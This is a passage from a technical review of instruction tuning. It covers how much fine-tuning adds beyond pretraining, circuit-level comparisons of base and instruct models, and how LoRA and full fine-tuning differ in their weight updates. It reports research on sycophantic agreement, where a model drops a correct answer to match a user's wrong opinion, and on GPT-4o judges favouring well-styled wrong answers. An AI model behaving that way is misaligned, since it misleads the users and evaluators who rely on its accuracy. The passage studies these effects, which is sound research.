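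A question about the cost of some pastries shows the remaining gap in mathematics. The base model just added up the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model set out the steps correctly and reached $204 + $160 + $330, but gave the sum as $894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that part of what alignment adds is an ability to reason and use context, which new wording can't supply. Their comparison includes the effects of reinforcement learning and of far more data than LIMA contains, so it doesn't show how much of that ability comes from instruction tuning.

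Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary instruction tuning. They took base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 or so examples of a task, usually starting with 100. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly according to a power law:

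P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. The exact form may not matter much, because a percentage can't grow like this forever and each curve is based on only a few dataset sizes. Still, the continuing rise is evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes to find out what was improving. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added data. They acknowledge that the model may be learning to apply an ability it already had, and accuracy alone can't distinguish this from learning a new one.

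They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA and compared it with versions tuned on 1,000 examples of the test task. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, while the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the same answers with the prompt from the LIMA paper, chose the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the other model's in 0.24%. If a judge can choose wrong answers because they are written in a pleasant style, its ratings will exaggerate how much a small, stylish dataset achieves. Hewitt and colleagues' win rates have the same weakness, so they are good evidence of whether a model responds like an assistant but much poorer evidence of whether its answers are right.

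Not all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and tested them on questions that combined an event with an older fact, such as who the father of Spotify's most streamed artist of 2023 was. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%. A version first trained to answer questions in several steps rose from 27% to 55%. That earlier training contained no new facts, so it seems to have helped the model use the ones it learned later.

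### How much information does fine-tuning add?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that people disagree about the hypothesis partly because it never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information one must add to a model to make it good at a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

In their version of the hypothesis, many useful tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so they looked for short programs that work, which give an upper limit on that length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, and others contained LoRA adapter weights. They didn't count the code of standard Python libraries when measuring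 length.

The programs could be very short. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Another program of about 500 bytes improved the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3's translation from English to French, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4. Half a kilobyte can't teach a model arithmetic or French, so the models must have had these abilities already.

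Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, that should be before the developers deliberately added instruction data, so the objection about hidden instructions applies less to this result.

Further improvement took more information. Reaching 78.4% in mathematics with Olmo 3 32B took about 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs barely improved on that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore agree with Raghavendra and colleagues that reaching the highest scores may take a lot of data, but they don't think this refutes the hypothesis, since most of the performance still takes very little information to reach. They reject Chen and colleagues' definition because they see no reason to count only changes in the output layer as superficial. In their tests, training that layer alone gave programs that were neither short nor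 especially accurate.

Surprisingly, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, which is five times as many as it needed for mathematics. These figures are upper limits, and someone might find shorter programs. But they are a reason to doubt that following precise instructions is only a matter of style, even if answering like an assistant is.

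The same way of counting shows why the number of trainable weights is a poor measure of how much a model learns. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that their mathematics training set contains about 30 million bits, and their smallest model has 3 billion weights. Full fine-tuning could change every weight, but the data would supply only about 0.01 bits per weight.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they learn to do so after pretraining. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied a simplified form of Lin and colleagues' method to one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For each token in its answers, they checked whether a smaller model from the same family would have chosen the same one.

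The most common differences were again in wording, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". But the differences did not fade as the answer went on. When the smaller model was an ordinary base or instruction-tuned model, the share of differing tokens fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as instruction following.

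The training data appear to matter more to this result than the model's size. The reasoning model had 32 billion weights and the others had 1.5 billion, but Li and colleagues also tried a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, and it agreed closely with the larger one throughout.

Disagreement was concentrated in the first few tokens of each sentence, where it fell from about 40% to 15%. Li and colleagues used this pattern to save computation by having the large model begin sentences and a smaller one finish them. On four sets of hard problems, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance. Tokens that seem stylistic can matter more here than in a polite opening, because a word like "wait" can determine whether a model checks its work, and in a long solution that can change the result.

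### The same test for LoRA and full fine-tuning

The studies so far mostly compare tuned models with base models, but *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses Lin and colleagues' measures to compare LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on the same instruction data. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues trained Llama-2, Mistral and Phi models on datasets ranging from LIMA to Tulu-V2-Mix, a mixture of 326,000 examples. LoRA had a rank of 8, and both methods used three epochs and a learning rate of 0.00005.

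Ghosh and colleagues found that models tuned with LoRA kept token probabilities close to those of the base models, however much data they were tuned on. Most of the change came in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities much more, throughout the sentence and for all kinds of words.

GPT-4 then rated answers to 800 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings for factual accuracy:

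| Model and data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 examples from Tulu-V2-Mix | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| Llama-2-7B, all 326,000 examples | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, 52,000 examples from Alpaca | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Llama-2-70B, 326,000 examples from Tulu-V2-Mix | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Mistral 7B, 52,000 examples from Alpaca | 4.29 | 1.20 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin its sentences, while the model's facts still come from pretraining. They also conclude that full fine-tuning damages what the model already knew.

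They attribute part of the damage to copied style. LIMA's answers are long and detailed, and a model that imitates them may run out of facts before it reaches the expected length and start making things up. To reduce this, they had GPT-4 shorten the answers. With LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the shortened data raised the helpfulness rating from 2.89 to 3.70 and the factual accuracy rating from 2.94 to 3.16, but slightly reduced depth. Their point about the risk of training on long answers seems sound, and it applies to both training methods.

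They also found that fully fine-tuned models borrowed false statements from their training data. Human experts marked false or useless phrases in the answers and looked for training examples about similar concepts that the phrases might have come from. They traced 87% of 1,000 phrases to such examples for full fine-tuning, but only 13.9% of 500 for LoRA. In one case, an answer about the longest and shortest English words contained material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

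Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the percentages depend on the experts' judgement of where a phrase came from. They also report that 81.2% of the words beginning with a shifted token occur in the training data, but this is weak evidence of copying because a large dataset will contain most common words anyway. The difference between 87% and 13.9% is much stronger evidence.

A more serious problem is that Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues searched for a good rate for full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B and settled on 0.00001, a fifth of the rate Ghosh and colleagues used. A rate that suits LoRA may well be too high when every weight is trained. The Mistral rating of 1.20, almost the lowest possible, looks more like the result of a failed training run than of losing some facts. The fully tuned Llama-2-7B also improved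 from 2.13 to 3.35 with more data, which fits poorly with the idea that absorbing instruction data causes the harm.

Some evidence suggests that full fine-tuning need not cause such large shifts. Vicuna, which is most likely a full fine-tune of Llama-2, had few shifted tokens in Lin and colleagues' tests. Ghosh and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat outscored all the models of that size they had tuned, and attributed this to reinforcement learning or better data. Their tables also contain at least one apparent copying error, since the 13B and 70B Llama models have identical ratings on all five measures after training on 52,000 medical examples, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

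Later work has mostly repeated the finding rather than tested it. In their 2026 survey, He and colleagues present the smaller token shift under LoRA as an established difference. They cite Biderman and colleagues in support, but those experiments measured forgetting, not copied phrases. No published study seems to have rerun the comparison with a separately chosen learning rate for each method. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general instruction data and say that data for a specific skill, such as mathematical reasoning, may behave differently. Their results therefore don't conflict with the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. They show that full fine-tuning can make a model repeat its training data in the wrong places, but not that this is unavoidable.

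## What changes in the network's components after instruction tuning

Token probabilities show how much tuning has changed a model's output, but not which components of the network caused the change. To identify them, researchers compare the components of a base model with the same components in its instruction-tuned version. In most of these comparisons, both versions use largely the same components for a given task, and tuning has strengthened or weakened some of them.

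### Attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Language models of this kind process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the stream z into

z′ = z + Attention(z)

z_next = z′ + MLP(z′)

The attention part of each layer consists of separate attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own pattern to the residual stream when the right input activates it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 in total.

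Because each head and neuron simply adds to the stream, researchers can change one contribution and leave the rest alone. In ablation, they replace a head's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy a head's output from the first run into the second. The first prompt might be a plain question that the model answers correctly, and the second the same question with a user's wrong opinion added. The effect of copying the head's output is

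(Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second)

where Δ is the score of the first run's answer minus the score of the second run's answer. An effect of 0 means that copying the output made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the first answer.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why patching and ablation can rank heads differently. Patching replaces only what differs between the two prompts, while ablation removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to the question.

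### Conflicts between the prompt and memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. One prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence without the sport for the model to complete. Some attention heads, called context heads, favour "basketball", and others, called memory heads, favour "soccer". Pandere and colleagues call the circuit (the heads and the connections between them) rewired if tuning makes a largely new set of heads important, and gated if the same heads stay important but with different strengths.

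The study compared the base and instruct versions of three models, using 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. The table shows how often each version followed the false statement.

| Model | One false sentence: base | One false sentence: instruct | Longer false passage: base | Longer false passage: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
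| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct versions rejected a single false sentence far more often than the base versions did. But they still nearly always accepted a longer false passage, such as one saying that the NBA had drafted Messi, so tuning gives little protection against well-written misinformation.

Pandere and colleagues looked for the heads involved by scoring each one on how much a small change in its output would move the model from one answer to the other. They then compared the top heads of the two versions by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. For example, two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. They had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as high and anything below 0.3 as rewiring, so Qwen is at the boundary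 for high overlap. Nearly all the shared heads were in the upper half of the network.

A second method scored the connections between components, which changed more than the heads did. The overlap between the 50 strongest connections before and after tuning was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. The overlap depends on the cut-off, and for the ten strongest connections it was 0.67 in all three models. A third method measured whether each head favoured the prompt or memory, and only two or three heads per model changed which one they favoured.

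The fourth method, ablation, gives the best evidence that the same heads still make the model follow the false sentence after instruction tuning. Averaging out the five strongest context heads made base Gemma follow the false sentence 83 percentage points less often, and instruct Gemma 34 points less often. Instruct Gemma started from a much lower rate, so the proportional drops are close, at 95% for base and 92% for instruct. The corresponding drops are 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. The fifth method, path patching, copies signals along particular routes through the network. Its results broadly agreed with the original ranking of heads, although none of its six correlations was statistically significant on its own.

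The overlap is far greater than chance, but a tuned model starts as an exact copy of the base model, so the two would be expected to share many important heads. The experiments also don't explain why the instruct versions became more sceptical. On a scale from −1 for memory to 1 for context, the heads' average role moved by less than 0.05, while the rate of following the false sentence fell by 41 to 50 points. Copying head outputs from the instruct version into the base version could show whether the heads cause this drop, but Pandere and colleagues leave such tests to future work. They also gave the instruct versions plain text without a chat template, so the results may not carry over to ordinary chat.

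### Heads for opinions and tasks

Chen, Ying and colleagues studied a similar conflict, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found attention heads in the first 17 layers that carry the user's opinion and heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. They tested only questions on which the model had switched to the user's wrong answer, so its agreement with that answer started at 100%. Copying in the outputs of four early heads from a run without the user's opinion reduced agreement to 13.5%.

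They then measured the effect of each head in the base version too:

| Comparison of base and instruct versions | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared heads among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between head effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

A slope of 1 means the effects were about the same size in both versions. The late heads hardly changed, while the effects of the early heads grew by about a third. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct version had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base version. That comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because these heads were chosen for having the strongest effects in the instruct version.

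Some of the growth may also come from the prompt format. Chen, Ying and colleagues used a chat template for the instruct version but not for the base version, which has none. The late heads barely changed despite the same difference in format, so the format doesn't affect every head. But it could well matter for heads that respond to what a user says.

Chen, Ying and colleagues compared opinion heads only on questions where both versions had given in, so the stronger heads they found don't show which version gives in more often. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Pandere and colleagues' finding that instruct models reject false statements more often. A user's opinion in a chat may also affect a model differently from an unattributed sentence in plain text.

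Base models already have heads that represent what a prompt is asking for. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, 2026) found them by passing each head's output directly through the model's output layer to see which words it favoured. When the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favours "cities", and other heads then retrieve "Tokyo". On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it.

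The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B had largely the same task heads as the instruct versions, though fewer for most tasks. Strengthening these heads corrected failed prompts about as often in both versions. Yang and colleagues counted a head only if a word for the task was among the ten words it promoted most strongly in at least 10% of prompts, so some of the instruct versions' additional heads may have existed in the base versions but been too weak to meet this threshold.

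This helps explain Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models can already match answers to instructions, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The 17 main tasks were simple, such as giving an antonym or translating a word, and the task heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

### Where the weights change

A head can behave differently after tuning even if its weights are unchanged, because its input from earlier components may have changed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copied weights instead of activity from the instruct version into the base version, replacing only the weights for one head or neuron.

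To judge the result, they needed an internal sign that the model was following an instruction. They took the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it, which gives a direction v. If F measures how closely a model's internal state points along v, the score of component c is

E(c) = [F(base with c from instruct) − F(base)] / [F(instruct) − F(base)]

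so a score of 1 would mean that this component's weights alone closed the whole gap.

Sun and colleagues tested six kinds of instruction from IFEval, mainly on Llama-3.2-3B. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, copying activity pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to MLP neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the middle heads badly damaged performance, but copying the instruct versions of those heads into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Copying the early neurons recovered much more. They conclude that early neurons help form a signal for the instruction, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. The important neurons differed considerably between instructions.

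Sun and colleagues also compared the weights directly. MLP weights, especially those in the matrix that controls how strongly each neuron responds, changed more on average than attention weights, relative to their original size. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison isn't a causal test, since a large change in a weight may have little effect on the output.

The copying experiments are better evidence, but they put attention heads at some disadvantage. Several heads can share the same key and value weights, so Sun and colleagues copied only each head's query and output weights. They also searched for neurons using an approximation, which for Llama-2-13B found only about half of the 1,000 neurons that the exact method ranked highest.

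These results may explain what Pandere and colleagues saw. The same late heads could produce different answers because tuning changed the neurons that feed them. A LoRA update restricted to attention layers, like Hu and colleagues' original one, can't change any MLP weights, so it has to produce the new behaviour in some other way.

### The wrapper hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing abilities is older than these comparisons. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested it in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They trained one model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In many of the fine-tuning examples, b occurred one more time than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

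After fine-tuning, the model did poorly when asked to count a's. But when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of this ability and damaged the one learned in fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition over an intact ability a "wrapper".

A similar result appeared in models trained on simple children's stories. One model was fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists, and another had never been trained on stories with twists. Both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model's share rose to 56% and the second's to 31%, so the first had probably kept some of its earlier ability.

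Jain and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into the counting data, and real instruction data may not contain one as easy to use. Their fine-tuning learning rates were also at most a tenth of the average pretraining rate. The higher of their two rates sometimes changed the model's computation more deeply, so fine-tuning can do more than add a thin wrapper.

Later work on larger models partly supports the idea. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites two studies. In one, by Prakash and colleagues, fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects. In the other, by Gupta and Gupta, supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved the use of context mostly through mechanisms the model already had.

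But training can also give heads new roles. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes models trained only on mathematics, through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a special token to mark the reasoning. Some heads that had been negligible in the base model became critical. These heads may have built on abilities the base model already had, but they are hard to describe as the same circuit with different strengths.

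Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found that attention heads can also lose a role. They asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving and repeated each word after 1 to 15 other words. Repetition made the base models more confident in the correct answer, however many words came in between. In most instruct models, this benefit faded with distance. Ablating the heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the benefit only in the base models.

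### Separating instruction tuning from later stages

The comparisons of released models above are confounded because most instruct models have also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by doing their own fine-tuning, and *Thinking Sparks!* examines supervised training alone as one of its cases.

The confound is a bigger problem for findings about what changed than for findings about what stayed the same. If the same heads are still important after every stage, supervised fine-tuning alone probably didn't replace them. But if opinion heads became stronger, preference training could easily be the cause, since people may prefer answers that agree with them.

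Checkpoints saved after each stage can help, but most developers don't release them, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out. The Allen Institute for AI did release them for OLMo 2, an earlier model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoints recall information from the prompt, and how accurately a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, can read out the same information.

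| Checkpoint | Recall failures per 400 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 |

Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. For this ability, supervised fine-tuning brought most of the change.

How much each stage contributes can differ between models and measures. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compares how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-weight model, supervised fine-tuning narrowed it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, supervised fine-tuning narrowed it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Because DPO always came after supervised fine-tuning, neither study can show what DPO would have done to a base model.

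The newer Olmo 3 is harder to use for this purpose, because its instruction tuning didn't start from the base model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites one study that looks inside OLMo 2. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that representations of the instruction helped select which circuit the model used, and they traced this through the base, supervised and DPO checkpoints. Repeating the head-by-head comparisons on those checkpoints would show whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO strengthens the opinion heads.

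## How full and low-rank updates change the weight matrices

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can reach almost the same loss on the same data while changing a model's weight matrices in different ways. Full fine-tuning spreads a weak change over hundreds of directions or more. LoRA confines its change to a few directions, some of which can become stronger than most of the directions that pretraining produced.

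### Singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers, its input, into another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The directions, called singular vectors, all have length 1. The u directions are at right angles to each other, as are the v directions. The numbers σ are the singular values, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the matrix's spectrum. A part with a large singular value has a strong effect on the output.

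A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. In an update from full fine-tuning, hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers often count how many of the largest singular values they need to account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values.

### A high-rank change that barely affects the spectrum

Biderman and colleagues applied SVD to Llama-2-7B models that they had fully fine-tuned on raw Python code. In one attention matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, about 2,000 singular vectors accounted for 90% of the variance both before and after training, and the two spectra were nearly identical. The difference between the tuned and original matrices had a spectrum of the same shape with much smaller values, so the change was small but not low-rank. Across the model, the rank of this difference, measured by the same 90% threshold, was 10 to 100 times that of usual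 LoRA settings, even at the earliest checkpoint. The rank grew with more training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

These findings are compatible because the size of a change and its rank are separate properties. No singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of the change, so a small change of any rank barely alters the spectrum. For example, if the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, the matrix has rank 4,096, but its largest singular value is only about 128s. Biderman and colleagues obtained spectra like those of their tuned models by adding a little noise to a weight matrix.

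A high rank therefore doesn't show that the model learned something complicated, or that a low-rank update wouldn't have been enough. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that instruction tuning might produce lower ranks than training on the raw text they analysed. Later evidence suggests that instruction-tuning updates are still far from low-rank. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the kind of question and answer data they used for LoRA. The updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, by a measure that equals n when there are n equally strong directions.

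LoRA's update differs from the first step. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η for the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the first changes to W are

- full fine-tuning: −ηG
- LoRA: −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

Multiplying the gradient by AᵀA removes every part of it outside the span of A's r rows, though training later changes those rows.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds strong new directions to a matrix that resemble none of the old ones. They call these intruder dimensions. To measure resemblance they use the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

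maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so only the size of the cosine matters. The procedure for finding intruders is:

1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix and of the tuned matrix.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of the tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. Compare each of them with every singular vector of the original matrix.
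4. Count it as an intruder if even its best match has a cosine below ε.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

A new direction can differ from every old one even though the old ones together span the whole space. In n dimensions, a direction with equal components along all n old directions has a cosine of only 1/√n with each. For n = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

A 100 by 100 diagonal matrix with singular values evenly spaced between 1 and 2 shows how a rank-1 update does this. Its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. The update is 10uuᵀ, where each of the 100 entries of u is 0.1, so u has length 1. It adds only 0.1 to every entry of the matrix, but these changes add up along u and raise the largest singular value from 2 to about 11.5. The new top singular vector is almost exactly u. Its cosine with each axis is its entry for that axis, and these entries all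 lie between 0.095 and 0.105. They are well below a threshold of 0.5, so the new vector is clearly an intruder.

Suppose the update had instead added 1 to each diagonal entry. The sum of the squared changes would again be 100, but the update's rank would be 100 instead of 1. Every singular vector would stay the same, and the singular values would rise to between 2 and 3. Real updates don't line up with the old directions so neatly, but the example shows why neither the size nor the rank of an update is enough to predict intruders.

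Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks and looked for intruders in the results. They also checked existing 7-billion-weight Llama models tuned on Alpaca, mathematics or code. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the ten strongest directions, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where more directions count as intruders. LoRA produced them at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. A Llama-2-7B model tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like the fully tuned one.

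The contrast is less clear for code. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions, they found similar numbers of intruders with both methods in models tuned on Magicoder's programming questions. They suggest that code is so different from ordinary text that any method has to change the matrices more.

*VeFA* (2025) objects to the definition itself, because reordering a network's neurons changes the singular vectors, and therefore the cosines, without changing what the network computes. It proposes a definition based on the spaces that the singular vectors span. The objection would be serious for two models trained separately, but it matters less for a base model and its fine-tuned copy, since fine-tuning starts from the same arrangement of neurons and is unlikely to reorder them.

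### Shrinking the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They then measured accuracy on the new task and loss on a sample of pretraining-like text. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the share of the rise in that loss that changing λ reversed.

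| Model and training data | LoRA rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, MetaMathQA | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Magicoder | 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Magicoder | 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | 12.8% |

In RoBERTa, weakening an original direction about as strong as an intruder made forgetting worse, so the benefit of weakening intruders doesn't extend to every strong direction. Strengthening the intruders also made forgetting worse. These results are good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting and that performance on the new task often doesn't depend on keeping them at full strength.

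But the intervention restored only part of the lost performance, at most 52% in the reported tests, for RoBERTa on duplicate questions. It targeted only the strongest intruder in each matrix, so intruders could account for a larger share of the loss. They can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets, since it produced almost none and still forgot more than LoRA in the standard comparisons. They are more useful for explaining why some LoRA runs forget much more than others.

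### When LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that, with their usual settings, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six RoBERTa tasks. The two methods had about the same accuracy, so the difference in forgetting was not just a result of LoRA learning less. But LoRA's advantage depended on the settings and in some cases reversed.

One such case was training with a high learning rate. They trained RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The final accuracies were similar, but higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and the highest rate caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Across these runs and their checkpoints, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. For the Llama-2-7B models it was 0.59, still fairly strong. The number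 of intruders had no significant correlation with task accuracy in either model.

Fixing the scaling factor α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, left accuracy about the same, but the high-rank adapters had many more intruder dimensions and forgot much more. A rank-768 adapter can use up to 768 directions, but with α at 8 its effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry much of the update, stayed below 50. Full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400.

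LoRA also forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA's performance on earlier tasks then fell faster at every rank, and low ranks did worst. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. This is a reason for developers who need several skills to keep separate adapters instead of merging them.

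### Predicting intruders from the original weights

Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong a low-rank update can be before it creates an intruder. For each matrix they calculate a critical strength θ from the spectrum of the original weights, assuming that the update's directions are unrelated to the old ones. The prediction is

s* = θ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. The number s* is how many times stronger the finished update could be before an intruder appears. A value below 1 means that there should be one already.

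On 18 adapters for several kinds of model, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Giving every matrix its adapter's median threshold would do slightly better, at 83%, though that median can be known only after measuring. The formula was better at ranking. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it put them in the right order 89% of the time. Intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted.

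The results also help explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ. In the fully tuned Qwen and Llama models, the strongest new component of the update typically reached less than 1% of the critical strength. Rank-256 LoRA created intruders in 8% to 17% of the matrices in the same two models, 0% in OLMo-2 and 91% in Mistral-7B. These rates depend heavily on the base model, so results from one model may not carry over to another.

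To test whether these matrices caused the damage, Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of the Mistral update but applied it only to the matrices where it exceeded the threshold. For comparison, they put the same total amount of change into the other matrices. Their measure of forgetting, perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss), rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the matrices above the threshold and to 39 when they changed the others. In Qwen and Llama, the corresponding difference was only about 1.5-fold.

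Mistral's 91% share of matrices with intruders may mostly reflect a learning rate that was too high. When Xie and Alanwar halved the rate, the share fell to 27%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised perplexity by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy in school mathematics was 68.8% instead of 64.6%. Halving the rate made little difference in Qwen, where few matrices had intruders at the original rate.

The two studies seem to disagree about how rank affects intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer at high ranks, while Xie and Alanwar found that the share of Mistral matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. Xie and Alanwar used the same learning rate at every rank, but Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as the rank rose in RoBERTa, using one eighth of the rank-8 rate at rank 64. Part of the benefit they attribute to high rank may therefore come from the lower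 rate. The rank-2,048 result is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a single model and is well beyond the ranks most people use.

### How much an adapter can hold

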